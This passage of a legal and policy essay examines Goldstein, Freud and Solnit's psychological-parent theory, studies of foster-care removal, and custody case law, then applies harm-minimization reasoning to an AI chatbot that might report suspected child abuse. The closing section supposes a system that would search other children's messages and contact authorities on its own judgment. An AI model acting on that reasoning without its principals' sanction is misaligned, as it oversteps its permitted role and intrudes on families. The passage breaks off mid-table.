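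If officials stay out of a home, the most powerful person there usually gets his way, so the same privacy can protect a loving couple's habits and a violent husband's. Gordon's research also suggested that some nineteenth-century families asked welfare agencies to help enforce the families' own standards of family life, so the conflict was not always between a family and the state.

GFS's grounds deal with only part of this problem. A wife can ask a court for custody if she leaves her husband, but she may be too afraid to leave, and a child cannot ask at all. Until another ground applies, the law treats the child's interests as merged with those of the father who frightens her.

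But broader grounds for removing children would not necessarily help these women. Even under GFS's narrow ground of repeatedly failing to prevent serious injury, a mother could lose her child because she was unable to stop her husband from beating the child. Gordon's objection supports measures against the violent adult more clearly than it supports foster care.

Guggenheim wanted to restrict the state even further than GFS did. He proposed that it intervene against the parents' will only to protect a child from an imminent risk of death or disfigurement. He thought American government had limited powers and only a modest interest in how parents raise children, which was that the children survive without gross harm. He argued that adding neglect or psychological harm as grounds for intervention would let officials judge families by the standards of their own class and culture. Officials already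 saw far more of poor families, who lived in crowded housing and could lose welfare benefits if they refused to let a caseworker in.

Read literally, Guggenheim's test leaves out sexual abuse, which even GFS accepted as a ground after a conviction, and perhaps a broken arm that will heal. It is wider than the GFS test on one point, because a court could order treatment to prevent disfigurement even if the child's life was not in danger. Guggenheim said that he meant it to indicate a direction and that others could add to it, though each addition would be vaguer. As a statute, it would leave too many children unprotected. It is more useful as a reminder that new grounds for intervention, including those Wald wanted to add, will be applied mainly to poor families.

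### Comparing children whom the state did and did not remove

Neither Goldstein, Freud and Solnit nor Wald could show what would have happened to the same children if the state had decided differently. Wald described a study that followed about 600 New York foster children for five years. Many who stayed in care looked better at the end than those who had gone home. But agencies chose which children to send home, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

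Economists have since found a partial solution. Agencies often assign each new case to the next investigator in line, so which investigator a family gets is close to a matter of luck. Some investigators remove children more readily than others.

Suppose two investigators each receive 100 similar cases. The lenient one removes 10 children and the strict one removes 20. Years later, the police have arrested 30 of the children in the first group and 32 in the second. The 10 additional removals led to two additional arrests, so removal raised the chance of arrest by about 20 percentage points for the children on whom the investigators would disagree. A difference of two arrests could easily be chance, so real studies need thousands of cases. The method also assumes that strict investigators affect children only by removing them. If they also arranged more help for the families they left together,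 the comparison would mix the effect of that help with the effect of removal.

Joseph Doyle used this method in a 2007 study of school-age children in Illinois. Those on the borderline of removal tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings. The difference was clearest for older children, but the estimates were imprecise. In Michigan, by contrast, Max Gross and Jason Baron found in 2022 that removal made borderline children safer and improved their schooling. The gains appeared after the children had left foster care, when most were back with their parents, which suggests that the parents had improved in the meantime. In a 2024 study of Sweden, Helénsdotter found that removal seriously damaged children's health and raised their risk of early death.

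These results can all be correct. Each study measures the effect on children whose cases officials disagreed about in one place and period, and a strict system has different borderline cases from a lenient one. The studies also differ in the children's ages, the quality of the foster homes, the length of stay and the help available to families at home. Short removals could explain the Michigan gains if they gave parents time and a strong reason to change, while a teenager who enters care in a worse system may lose his school and friends and gain little.

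The borderline children matter most for GFS's proposal, since most of them would probably fall outside its grounds for intervention. The Illinois and Swedish results support leaving such children at home. The Michigan result counts against GFS's proposal in two ways. Intervention helped children whom GFS would mostly have left alone, and it did so by returning them to their parents, who would have lost their rights under GFS's rule if they had seriously injured the child. None of the studies shows what to do about the children whom every investigator would remove.

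GFS also thought that an investigation alone could harm a child. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that investigators visit the families of about 37 percent of American children during childhood, so even a small harm would matter. But in the paper's randomized trial, giving some child protection workers access to a computer-generated risk score reduced hospital admissions for children's injuries by 21 percent. The number of investigations did not rise, because the workers directed their visits to children in greater danger.

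### Texas and Singapore in 2026

Texas has moved some way toward GFS's position. WTOP, a Washington news outlet, reports that a 2021 law narrowed the definition of neglect so that intervention requires "immediate harm" rather than "substantial risk." The legislature also barred the state's child protection agency from removing a child solely on the opinion of a medical expert the agency has under contract. Since 2023, investigators have had to tell parents in writing that they may refuse an interview or have a lawyer present. Removals fell from 19,070 in 2016 to 10,011 in 2025.

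The courts have also become more demanding. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court rejected the agency's arguments for ending a parent's rights in two cases. That month, an Austin judge ruled for Temecia and Rodney Jackson, whose newborn daughter the state had briefly taken in 2023 after they disagreed with a pediatrician about treating her jaundice. The agency had recorded that it was "unable to determine" whether they had abused her and had given them no way to appeal. The judge held that this violated their constitutional right to due process.

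The fall in removals does not show whether Texas children are safer. It also began before the 2021 law, after lawmakers made other changes in 2017. Vicki Spriggs, head of a Texas organization whose volunteers represent children in court, agrees that officials once misused removal against poor families. She worries that the state has raised its threshold for removal just as families are losing jobs, food assistance and medical coverage. GFS would have shared her concern about support for poor families.

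Texas's record illustrates both sides of the argument. In 2004 a nine-year-old boy in Arlington starved despite six visits from child protection workers, the kind of case that moved Wald. Texas has also spent more than $200 million on a lawsuit over dangerous conditions in foster care, and at least two children died in the care of a company that managed foster placements around Dallas.

A Singapore judgment published on 22 June 2026 shows the two steps in a system with broader grounds for intervention. According to The Straits Times' *Judge denies MSF's bid for baby boy to be placed in foster care* (2026), officials had removed a nine-month-old boy after repeated fights between his parents. During one fight, the adults passed the baby around while his grandmother suffered a broken nose. The boy also had a club foot and needed a brace for 23 hours a day, but had worn his first one for only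 four days. The ministry asked to place him in foster care for a year.

District judge Chua Wei Yuan found that the boy needed protection, because he could easily have been dropped or struck and because exposure to violence might impair his development. The judge considered separately where the boy should live. Each parent could look after him alone, and the danger came from having both in the same home. The mother had also followed the medical treatment since the father moved out. The judge called removal a last resort and returned the boy to her under the supervision of a welfare officer, who had to approve the father's visits.

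Under GFS's rules the state would probably have had no ground to act. Nobody had seriously injured the boy or, as far as the report shows, tried to, and a club foot is not fatal. A court could have become involved only if one of the parents asked it to decide custody. GFS would have welcomed the boy's return to his mother but objected to the supervision, which they thought harmed a child's trust in his parents. But an officer's visits seem unlikely to weaken a baby's belief that his mother is all-powerful, and they might keep him out of another fight. The father has appealed.

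## How courts have used the psychological parent

Courts accepted the idea of the psychological parent much more readily than the rest of the proposal. Judges refused exclusivity, and no state confined itself to GFS's narrow grounds for intervention, but by the mid-1970s judges were citing the 1973 book in disputes between parents and the people who had raised their children. Taub points out that the theory made these people's claims legitimate because a psychological parent need not be a blood relative, though the foster parents in her main example lost their case.

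### Foster parents at the Supreme Court

In *Smith v. Organization of Foster Families for Equality & Reform* (1977), usually shortened to *OFFER*, the U.S. Supreme Court heard a suit brought by several New York foster parents on behalf of everyone who had looked after a foster child for a year or more. They argued that by then a psychological tie had made the foster family the child's "psychological family." They also argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, protected such a family as a unit. Joseph and Sonja Goldstein were among the lawyers who filed a brief supporting them. Guggenheim, who attacked the theory a few years later, worked on the foster parents' own brief.

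New York already gave foster parents some protection. An agency had to give them ten days' notice before removing a child, and they could ask for a conference with officials before the removal, but they could get a full hearing only afterward. New York City also offered a full hearing beforehand if the child was moving to another foster home. Once a child had been in care for eighteen months, foster parents could ask a family court to review the agency's plan. A lower federal court found these protections inadequate and required a hearing before every removal. The court had appointed a separate lawyer for the foster children, and that lawyer appealed against the ruling in the foster parents' favor.

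The families in the case had little in common. Madeleine Smith had raised a brother and sister since 1970, with no contact from their mother. The agency wanted to move them because Smith had arthritis. The Lhotans were raising four sisters, and the agency apparently thought they had become too emotionally involved and were hindering the girls' return to their mother. State courts returned all four sisters to her, and they were reportedly adjusting well. Naomi Rodriguez, a blind woman who joined the case on the other side, had placed her newborn son in care during marital difficulties and asked for him back three months later. The agency resisted, and it took her three years to win him back in court. Giving foster parents a right after one year would have helped Smith keep the children, but it would also have given the foster parents of Rodriguez's son a claim while she was still fighting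 the agency.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, accepted that a foster family can mean as much to a child as a family by birth, at least if the child arrived as an infant and stayed for years. But he noted that a foster family exists because of a contract with the state, and that protecting it against removal can mean limiting the rights of the natural parents, which do not come from the state. He concluded that New York's procedures were adequate even if foster parents had a protected interest, so he did not decide whether they did. In a footnote he called the 1973 book "controversial" and declined to rule on its theory, because nobody disputed that foster parents and children are often very close. Three justices would have rejected the claim to a protected interest outright. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for them that a foster parent who had taken over a parent's emotional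 role represented "not a triumph of the system" but a failure.

Brennan's concern for natural parents applied to only a small share of these removals. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that, of the New York children removed in 1973–74 after a year or more in a foster home, about 80 percent went to another foster placement, 13 percent returned to their parents, and 7 percent were adopted. A right to a hearing would mostly have protected children from agencies that moved them between foster placements, and GFS's argument is strongest in those cases.

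The Supreme Court has considered the rights of foster parents in only one later case, *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), according to *Remembering Who Foster Care Is For*, a law review article about that decision. State judges therefore had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a child's tie to a caretaker.

### When a broken bond counts as harm

New York's highest court had already faced the question in *Bennett v. Jeffreys* (1976). An unmarried fifteen-year-old had given her newborn daughter to a former schoolmate of the baby's grandmother. Eight years later the mother was in college and wanted the girl back, and nobody had shown she was unfit.

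Chief Judge Charles Breitel set out a two-step rule. A parent keeps custody against a non-parent unless the parent has surrendered, abandoned or persistently neglected the child, the parent is unfit, or there are other "extraordinary circumstances." A judge may ask what would be best for the child only if one of these exceptions applies. A long separation could be an extraordinary circumstance, because "the psychological trauma of removal is grave enough to threaten destruction of the child." Breitel kept the parent's stronger claim as a threshold, which GFS would have dropped. He also warned courts not to reward people who obtain a child by kidnapping or other unlawful means.

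The court sent the case back for a new hearing. By then the girl had lived with her biological mother for more than a year under an earlier order. A child specialist from Yale testified that she was unhappy there and still regarded the woman who had raised her as her mother. In 1977 an appeals court approved her return to that woman. The girl's attachment to her had survived the separation, as Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would have expected of a child that age.

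New Jersey's courts went further and treated the loss of a child's tie to its psychological parents as a harm in itself. In *Sorentino v. Family & Children's Society* (1976), an agency had pressured a teenage mother into giving up her baby, and the state's Supreme Court agreed that her surrender was invalid. Ordinarily the child would have been returned, but it had lived with the couple hoping to adopt it for most of its life. The court therefore ordered a hearing at which the couple had to prove that moving the child would cause it serious psychological harm. They did, and the child stayed with them.

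The same reasoning later entered cases in which the state wanted to end a parent's rights. These normally require proof that the parent has harmed the child or cannot provide a safe home. New Jersey judges reasoned as follows:

1. The parent was not ready to take the child back for a long time.
2. During that time the child became attached to the foster parents.
3. Separating them would now cause the child serious and lasting harm.
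4. The parent's delay caused this harm, so it counts against the parent.

The fourth step is weak because some of the delay is the fault of the agency that arranged too few visits, or of the court that postponed hearings. New Jersey's 1992 decisions reduced the danger by requiring expert proof of the harm. The legislature later wrote the idea into the statute, but removed the sentence in 2021. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that judges may no longer treat separation from foster parents as harm that the parent failed to remove. Judges may still consider the child's bond with the foster parents under the statute's last requirement, that ending the parent's rights not do more harm than good. Since the state must prove every requirement, a strong foster bond can no longer make up for weak evidence against the parent.

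### The book as settled fact

Davis, a former New York family court judge, concluded in a 1987 *Harvard Law Review* article, *"There Is a Book Out There..."*, that judges generally treated the theory as settled fact.

Lawyers distinguish adjudicative facts, which concern the parties, from legislative facts, which are general claims that a court uses in deciding what the law should be. Whether a father visited his daughter is an adjudicative fact. Witnesses testify about it, and the other side can cross-examine them. The claim that young children are gravely harmed by losing a caretaker is a legislative fact, and a judge can take it from a book after the evidence has closed, without warning anyone.

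In *Reflow*, the Oregon appeals court relied on GFS's book for the importance of continuity. A later judge can cite *Reflow* instead of the book. The claim is then a legal precedent, which lawyers attack with other precedents, and there is no obvious way to introduce a psychologist's new evidence. A mother who learned only from the judgment that the judge had relied on the book had no chance to call a critic such as Waters as a witness. The thousand or more custody decisions that mention the least detrimental alternative therefore show how widely the idea spread, but they are poor evidence that it is right.

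Davis called for courts to change how they receive such claims. The simplest change is to tell both sides which scientific claims the judge is considering and invite them to respond. This would take little extra work in an appeals court, where the parties already submit written arguments. It would be harder in a crowded family court, and poor parents would need lawyers with time to read the psychological research.

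Judges were also selective. Elwyn was typical in accepting the book's authority on child development but not on exclusivity. Judges were entitled to separate the two, since a claim about what hurts children does not settle who should have power over them. But if they could see that the remedy was open to dispute, they should have suspected that the psychology might be too.

### Adding a parent

From the 1990s, the concept of the psychological parent also appeared in cases where two adults, often a lesbian couple, had raised a child together but only one was a legal parent. When they separated, the legal parent could treat the other as a stranger to the child.

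Sandra Holtzman and Elsbeth Knott had lived together for years when Knott gave birth to a son in 1988. They raised him together until they separated in 1993, and Knott then cut off contact. In *In re Custody of H.S.H.-K.* (1995), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that no statute let Holtzman ask for visits. It held that judges could use their general power to protect a child's interests if she proved four things:

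1. The legal parent agreed to the other adult's forming a parent-like relationship with the child, and encouraged it. This excludes a kidnapper, and also an admirer who became close to the child against the parent's wishes.
2. The adult and the child lived in the same household, which excludes most grandparents, teachers and family friends.
3. The adult took on a parent's obligations, with significant responsibility for the child's care, education and development, and did not expect payment. A nanny fails this test however much she loves the child.
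4. The adult held this role long enough to form a bonded and dependent relationship with the child that is parental in nature.

The legal parent must also have interfered substantially with the relationship, and the other adult must have gone to court within a reasonable time. Only then does the judge ask whether visits would be best for the child.

The fourth element is close to GFS's definition. The others concern how the adult came to be looking after the child, a question GFS had set aside. Because the legal parent created the relationship between the child and the other adult, a court that protects it is holding her to her own choice. This justification does not apply when there are two legal parents and only one agreed. Maryland's highest court, which had adopted the Wisconsin test, ruled in 2021 that both parents must normally have consented.

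New Jersey adopted the test in *V.C. v. M.J.B.* (2000), which concerned twins whom two women had raised together for about two years. The court used the term "psychological parent" and held that anyone who meets the test is treated as equal to the legal parent in disputes over custody and visits. The child's best interests then decide the case, but the legal parent wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The court allowed V.C. regular visits but no share in decisions about the twins, partly because she had not been involved in those decisions during almost four years of litigation.

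GFS would have objected to the New Jersey court using their definition to order visits that the twins' mother opposed. They could have accepted that both women were psychological parents when the couple separated, but they wanted a court to choose one and leave the other with no enforceable right to visit.

Two months after that decision, the U.S. Supreme Court limited what courts can order against a parent's wishes. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a mother was willing to allow her late partner's parents some visits with her children, but fewer than they asked for. A Washington judge ordered more, under a statute that let "any person" request visits at "any time" if the visits would be best for the child. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, held that the order violated the mother's constitutional right to bring up her children. Nobody had claimed she was unfit, and the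 judge had given her opinion no special weight.

O'Connor left open whether a non-parent must always prove that the child would otherwise suffer harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, thought a parent's right might be weaker against "another parent or a de facto parent" than against a stranger. State courts have since relied on this distinction. The four-part test fits *Troxel* fairly well because courts applying it examine the parent's own past decisions before considering what is best for the child.

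The 2017 Uniform Parentage Act, a model statute that states may adopt, lets psychological parents become legal parents if they qualify as "de facto parents." Claimants must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they lived with the child for a significant period, consistently took care of the child, accepted a parent's full and permanent responsibilities without expecting payment, and presented the child as their own. They must also prove that they have a bonded and dependent relationship with the child, that another parent supported it, and that continuing it is in the child's best interests. A successful claimant becomes a parent for all purposes, with a duty to support the child. The act offers states a version that allows more than two legal parents if recognizing only two would be detrimental to the child. Washington, Vermont and Connecticut are among the states with de facto parent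 provisions modeled on the act.

Applying the tests to four adults shows how far the law has moved from the 1973 definition.

| Adult | GFS, 1973 | Four-part test | Uniform Parentage Act, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner who raised the child with the mother | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is best for the child |
| Nanny who provides nearly all the care | Yes, on the wording | No, because she is paid | No, because she is paid |
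| Foster parent of five years | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |
| Aunt who took the child in at the mother's request | Yes | Probably | Only if she presented the child as her own |

Foster parents usually fail to qualify as psychological parents because the state pays them and because an agency, rather than a parent, created the relationship. Yet Goldstein, Freud and Solnit had most wanted to protect foster parents.

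### Indigenous children

In *Racine v. Woods* (1983), the Supreme Court of Canada approved the adoption of a seven-year-old Ojibway girl by Sandra Racine and her husband Allan, who was Métis. Child welfare officials had taken the girl from her mother when she was six weeks old, and she had lived with the couple for most of her life. Her mother had overcome a drinking problem and wanted her back. Justice Bertha Wilson wrote that "the significance of cultural background and heritage as opposed to bonding abates over time."

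By Wilson's reasoning, each month in the new home both strengthens the child's tie there and reduces the weight the court gives her heritage. Wilson's critics, including the legal scholar Marlee Kline, argued that such reasoning made the removal of Indigenous children look like a neutral decision about each child's welfare. The background was the "Sixties Scoop," in which Canadian agencies placed thousands of Indigenous children with non-Indigenous families. In the 2021 census, Indigenous children made up 7.7 percent of Canadian children under fifteen but 53.8 percent of those in foster care.

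Race is not part of the bonding argument, but the agency decides whom the child will bond with. Suppose an agency removes 100 Indigenous children and places 70 of them in non-Indigenous homes because it has few Indigenous foster families. Two years later, relatives of 40 of the 70 come forward. If judges always protect the child's bond with the foster parents, all 70 stay and the agency's first choice becomes permanent. If judges always prefer relatives, 30 stay, but 40 children lose the adults who have raised them. Finding the relatives in the first month would avoid most of this harm, which neither rule can do after two years.

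GFS's advice that judges ignore long-term predictions is also a problem here, because a child cut off from her people may feel the loss most in adolescence, when she asks who she is and how others see her. The court in *Racine* heard evidence about this risk and thought the Racines could help the child through it. A judge who follows GFS strictly would not consider it. In 2019 the Canadian social work scholar Peter Choate and his colleagues added that courts apply an attachment theory built around a few parents to communities where many relatives raise a child. Attachment theory does not require a focus on a few parents, as Forslund and colleagues make clear, but the judges in these cases often assumed it did.

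In the United States, Congress had already passed the Indian Child Welfare Act in 1978. Surveys from 1969 and 1974 had suggested that 25 to 35 percent of Native American children in states with large Native populations were living apart from their families, and that about 85 percent of those in foster care were in non-Indian homes. The act gave tribal courts authority over many custody cases involving Native American children. To place a child in foster care, a state must show that staying with the parent is likely to cause the child serious emotional or physical damage, and to end a parent's rights, it must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. For adoptions, the act gives preference to relatives, then other members of the tribe, then other Indian families, unless a judge finds good cause to depart from that order.

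The Supreme Court considered the problem of bonding in a 1989 case about Choctaw twins whom a non-Indian couple had adopted soon after birth. It ruled that only the tribal court could decide where the twins should live, though they had been with the couple for three years. Justice Brennan, who had also written *OFFER*, acknowledged that separation would be painful, but he refused to let the passage of time decide the case because that would reward whoever kept a child during a long lawsuit. The tribal court then left the twins with their adoptive mother and arranged contact with their relatives.

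Federal regulations from 2016 address the same danger by barring judges from departing from the placement preferences solely because of ordinary bonding in a home where an agency placed the child in violation of the act. This rule makes fault relevant, which GFS refused to do, but only where the agency broke the law.

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the plaintiffs challenged the whole Indian Child Welfare Act. The Brackeens, a white couple in Texas, had fostered a boy with Navajo and Cherokee parents since he was ten months old. A psychological expert described the strong bond between them, and his parents and grandmother wanted him to stay with the couple. A state judge still refused the adoption because the Navajo Nation had found another home. That placement fell through, and the couple adopted him. The Supreme Court upheld the act 7–2, holding that Congress had the power to pass it.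 It did not decide whether the placement preferences discriminate by race, because none of the plaintiffs had standing to raise the question.

The stated purpose of the Indian Child Welfare Act is to serve tribes as well as children. This roughly meets Goldstein's condition that a society may put other interests ahead of a child's ties if it is honest about doing so. The act is harder to defend when everyone in the boy's family wants him to stay with his foster parents, as in the Brackeens' case. A tribe's interest in its future is real, but placing him with strangers in another state would have separated him from every adult he knew.

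Canada has also moved away from *Racine*. A 2019 federal law gives priority to an Indigenous child's parents, then relatives, then the child's community, while requiring judges to give primary weight to the child's safety and well-being. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2024.

The argument also arises for other minority children. Sahan Journal's *A Black family struggles to adopt two of its youngest members* describes two biracial brothers in Minnesota, aged six and seven, who had lived in four foster homes since 2020. Their aunt, a Black child welfare worker in Oklahoma, visited every month and wanted to adopt them. The county preferred their latest foster mother, a white woman, arguing that another move would cause more suffering. State officials rejected the county's plan and criticized it for minimizing the importance of relatives, but a county judge ruled that the foster mother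 should adopt. The county was probably right that moving hurts children, but the boys had gone through four homes under its care, and an early move to the aunt might have spared them several of those moves.

### Disputes in 2026

ABC News' *Couple reaches custody agreement with daughter's biological parents after alleged IVF mix-up* (2026) covers a Florida couple whose fertility clinic had apparently implanted another couple's embryo. The couples settled, and the couple who had the baby remain her custodial parents, as Kerich (2026) reports in *Family at center of IVF mix-up reaches agreement with child's biological parents*. The psychological parent concept would have helped a judge little at first, because a newborn has not yet formed an attachment that observers can detect, but it would have favored the couple raising her more with each month the dispute continued.

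A Massachusetts dispute involved a much older child. Boston 25 News' *New Bedford foster parents fight to keep child in U.S* describes an eight-year-old girl who lived with the same foster parents for more than three years after an emergency placement in 2021. They expected to adopt her. Her mother was fifteen when the girl was born and has lost her parental rights. Her father, then twenty-nine, never had custody and has been deported to Guatemala, a country the girl does not know. The Massachusetts Department of Children and Families' *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion* (2026), evidently in the same case, states that a juvenile court ordered in September 2025 that she be reunited with her father because this was in her best interest. The department planned to take her to Guatemala as early as February 5, 2026, but a court halted the plan.

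The father's history of care makes him look much more like Goldstein's unknown father than a parent getting his child back. But the foster parents' case had also become weaker. The department had removed the girl in November after a domestic violence incident. The resulting case was dismissed, with no criminal charges, but the girl did not return. Since she no longer lived with the couple, going to Guatemala would mean leaving a country and a language and losing any chance of returning to them.

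*Matter of Baby A. (Mary B.L.--Robert A.L.)* (2026), a New York Appellate Division case, concerns twins, a boy and a girl, born through surrogacy in November 2023. Before the birth, a judge declared Mary and Robert Lewis the twins' only legal parents. Their lawyer then learned that Robert had never signed the surrogacy agreement and knew nothing about it. A second judge canceled the ruling on the court's own initiative, and the county placed the newborns with a foster family. All three adults had signed a new agreement shortly before the birth, but the statute requires a signed agreement before the medical procedures begin.

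Nothing more seems to have happened in court until April 2025, when Robert asked a third judge to undo the cancellation. In October 2025 that judge declared the couple the legal parents and ordered the twins transferred to them immediately. He reasoned that he did not need to consider the twins' best interests because the Lewises and the surrogate all agreed about who should be the parents. The twins' lawyer appealed, and the appeals court kept the twins where they were during the appeal. On May 1, 2026, it reversed the decision. When a surrogacy agreement is invalid, the statute requires judges to decide by the parties' intent while "taking into account the best interests of the child." The court ordered an immediate hearing on the parties' intent and the twins' best interests.

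The twins now live with the Lewises. IBTimes UK's *MaryBeth Lewis Avoids Jail Over Surrogacy Case as Foster Parents Say Goodbye* reports that the foster parents, who had hoped to adopt, found the handover "excruciating," and that the toddlers hardly understood why they were leaving. The family court's records are sealed, so the public does not know what the new hearing decided or whether it took place before the twins moved. Mary Lewis, who is 69 and already had thirteen children, pleaded guilty to three misdemeanor counts over the surrogacy documents and received a conditional discharge.

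GFS's guidelines would have favored the foster parents from late 2024, after a year of continuous care, but the case law on psychological parents gave them almost no help. They would fail the four-part test because the county chose them and no legal parent had invited them to become the twins' parents. Under *OFFER*, any constitutional claim they had would be weakest against people the law recognized as parents. Only the children's lawyer could raise the twins' ties to the foster parents in the appeals court.

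Both sides could point to someone else's wrongdoing. Mary Lewis had submitted false documents to a court, and Breitel's warning about rewarding people who break the law applies to her. But Robert had not deceived anyone, and he argued that the second judge had acted without giving the couple a hearing. A prompt hearing in December 2023 on whether the Lewises should raise the twins would have harmed the children very little, whatever the outcome, but by 2026 a hearing would inevitably hurt them.

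A gradual handover and regular visits with the foster parents, which attachment researchers recommend, could still have reduced the harm. IBTimes UK reports no arrangement for future contact, and the foster parents say they are looking for ways to reconnect with the twins.

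## What minimizing harm implies for an AI that could intervene

A rule of minimizing harm does not by itself limit how much anyone may intervene, because staying out can also do harm. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her, and there is a 20 percent chance that she is in serious danger. If she is, she would suffer 60 points of harm, so telling nobody has an expected harm of 12. Calling a child-abuse hotline would remove the danger but do 5 points of harm by upsetting her family. A system built to minimize harm should make the call. On these invented numbers, it should also call about any child whose chance of danger is above one in twelve, and it would have a reason to search other children's messages for signs of trouble.

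Since minimizing harm on a common scale is the same as maximizing welfare, GFS needed more than the word "detrimental" to justify limiting state intervention. They also argued that the state is too crude to replace a parent, that officials cannot supervise a relationship day to day, that nobody can predict far ahead, and that anyone who wants to break a child's ties must justify it. Most of these are claims about what judges and social workers can do, and they may not be true of an AI that talks to a child for hours a day.

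Nobody seems to have applied GFS's standard to AI, so any application is an inference from their reasoning. Huntington comes closest in *AI Companions and Family Law*, which uses family law and attachment theory to argue that the state should regulate AI companions, chatbots that act as friends, partners or therapists. AI researchers have more readily borrowed the best-interests standard. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals with systems that have a duty, like a trustee's, to serve someone else's interests. It suggests learning those interests from people's behavior, their stated preferences or measurements of their well-being, and doubts that many people can judge what is best for someone else. It makes the task manageable by considering only the interests a person has in a particular role, so a budgeting assistant would look after the user's finances but not her marriage.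 That limits intervention more than an instruction to minimize harm would, since harm can occur in any part of a person's life.

### Which of GFS's reasons apply to a machine

The state is crude partly because it intervenes rarely and has few options. A chatbot can take much smaller steps, such as asking the girl another question, suggesting that she talk to an aunt, or raising the subject again the next day. But if it contacts the authorities, the officials GFS distrusted take over, and its report may bring an investigator to the house just as a teacher's might. GFS's premise therefore applies much less to what an AI says to a child than to what it reports to the state.

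An AI companion is also around far more than a judge or caseworker. Huntington cites an estimate that the average user spends several hours a day with one. A companion could notice signs of trouble weeks before a caseworker's next visit, though it would have only the child's side of the story. But noticing is the easier part of what GFS thought the state could not do. A companion, like a judge, cannot make a mother enjoy her daughter's company. Huntington also warns that a companion in the home will be listening and recording, and that child protection agencies could use it to watch poor families and families of color more closely.

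Prediction is difficult even with far more information than a judge usually has. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) studied 277 families that had left the care of an agency in the Midwest, training 14 models on caseworkers' notes and scores from two common risk questionnaires to predict which children would return to their parents. The best model that used only questionnaire scores was right 86.4 percent of the time, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. Guessing "not going home" at random for one family in five would have identified about 20 percent. The best model that used only the notes identified 35.7 percent.

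These were simple models trained on few families, and a current language model might extract more information from the same notes. But caseworkers and courts partly decided the outcome, and no record of the family fully determines their decisions. A chatbot's long transcripts may have the same limitation, because what happens to a child depends on people who are not in the conversation.

The burden of proof is the same whoever wants to intervene, and it matters more for an AI because of the scale at which it operates. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, one in a thousand of whom is in serious danger. An alarm that catches 90 percent of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 900 who are in danger and 9,990 who are not. Only about one alarm in twelve is correct. Even with the numbers in the girl's case, which favor intervening, reporting every alarm would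 do about as much harm as good.

Asking questions first could change this. If follow-up questions cleared nine-tenths of the false alarms but also a fifth of the true ones, 1,719 alarms would remain, and 42 percent of them would be true. The system would also have dismissed the alarms for 180 children in danger. GFS regarded inquiries as harmful in themselves, but a teenager who has brought up the subject will probably mind a question less than a family would mind an investigator at the door.

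### Harm compared with what

Whether silence counts as harm depends on what one compares it with. On the most common definition in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a measure that an AI system could use. Harm is the expected amount by which an action leaves a person worse off than she would have been under a chosen default action, and benefit is the expected amount by which it leaves her better off.

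The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent of patients alive, but the second kills some people who would have recovered without it.

| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 80% | 30% | 0% |
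| Second treatment | 80% | 40% | 10% |

For each treatment, benefit minus harm is 30 points, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's benefit minus its harm always equals the difference in expected welfare between that action and the default. A system that maximizes welfare therefore ranks the two treatments equally. To make it choose the first, they subtract from the welfare score the harm multiplied by a number they call harm aversion. With a harm aversion of 1, the first treatment scores 80 and the second 70.

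Mathematical harm aversion works roughly like GFS's burden of proof. It makes the system hold back unless the expected benefit is clearly larger than the harm. But it only restrains intervention if the default is not to intervene, and Richens and colleagues point out that the default can be something else. For example, a researcher might compare a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent doctor's decisions with standard medical practice.

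The choice of default can reverse the decision in the girl's case. Suppose the system has a harm aversion of 2. If the default is silence, calling does 5 points of harm to each of the four girls in five who were not in danger, an expected harm of 4. If the default is to call, silence does 55 points of harm to the one girl in five who was in danger, an expected harm of 11.

| Default | Score for silence | Score for calling | Higher score |
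|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | −12 | −5 − (2 × 4) = −13 | Silence |
| Calling | −12 − (2 × 11) = −34 | −5 | Calling |

The facts about the girl are the same in both rows. The first row treats the chatbot like a stranger who overhears her, and the second treats it like a teacher, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. We cannot determine mathematically which comparison is right. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm partly by comparison with a default level of welfare, and it likewise assumes that whoever builds the causal model has already supplied the default.

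A cautious choice can still be an intervention, and it can do harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, which returns $100 on average with a standard deviation of $100. An assistant built to avoid risk above all else would cancel the investment and give her back the $80, but Alice would have done better without its help about 58 percent of the time. Removing a child from home "to be safe" can be the same kind of mistake.

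It is also unclear which point in time the default should come from. Suppose a lonely boy has confided in an AI companion every evening for a year and has stopped seeing his friends. Ending the conversations might undo some harm if the default is a life in which he never met the companion, but it takes away something he depends on if the default is his present life. GFS faced a similar choice when the state had wrongly removed a child, and they always started from the child's present ties. For an AI companion, that starting point would let a company make a child dependent on its product and then cite the dependence as a reason to continue.

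The later paper *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions at each step in a series of decisions, instead of measuring harm against a fixed default. If one action is better on average, its harm rate is the share of people who would do worse under it than under the other. In the girl's case, calling the hotline is better on average, but its harm rate is 80 percent. A designer needs to consider both measures, because the average alone hides this harm, and the harm rate alone would rule out calling and leave the girls who are in danger without help.

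Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem with judging harm by comparing options two at a time. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, the second is less harmful than the first and the third is less harmful than the second, yet the third is more harmful than the first. The same can happen when a chatbot that has heard about violence at home compares its options, if harm means the share of children left worse off. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of family, and the numbers are scores for the child's welfare.

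| | Keep it private | Tell the other parent | Call the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real danger | 3 | 2 | 1 |
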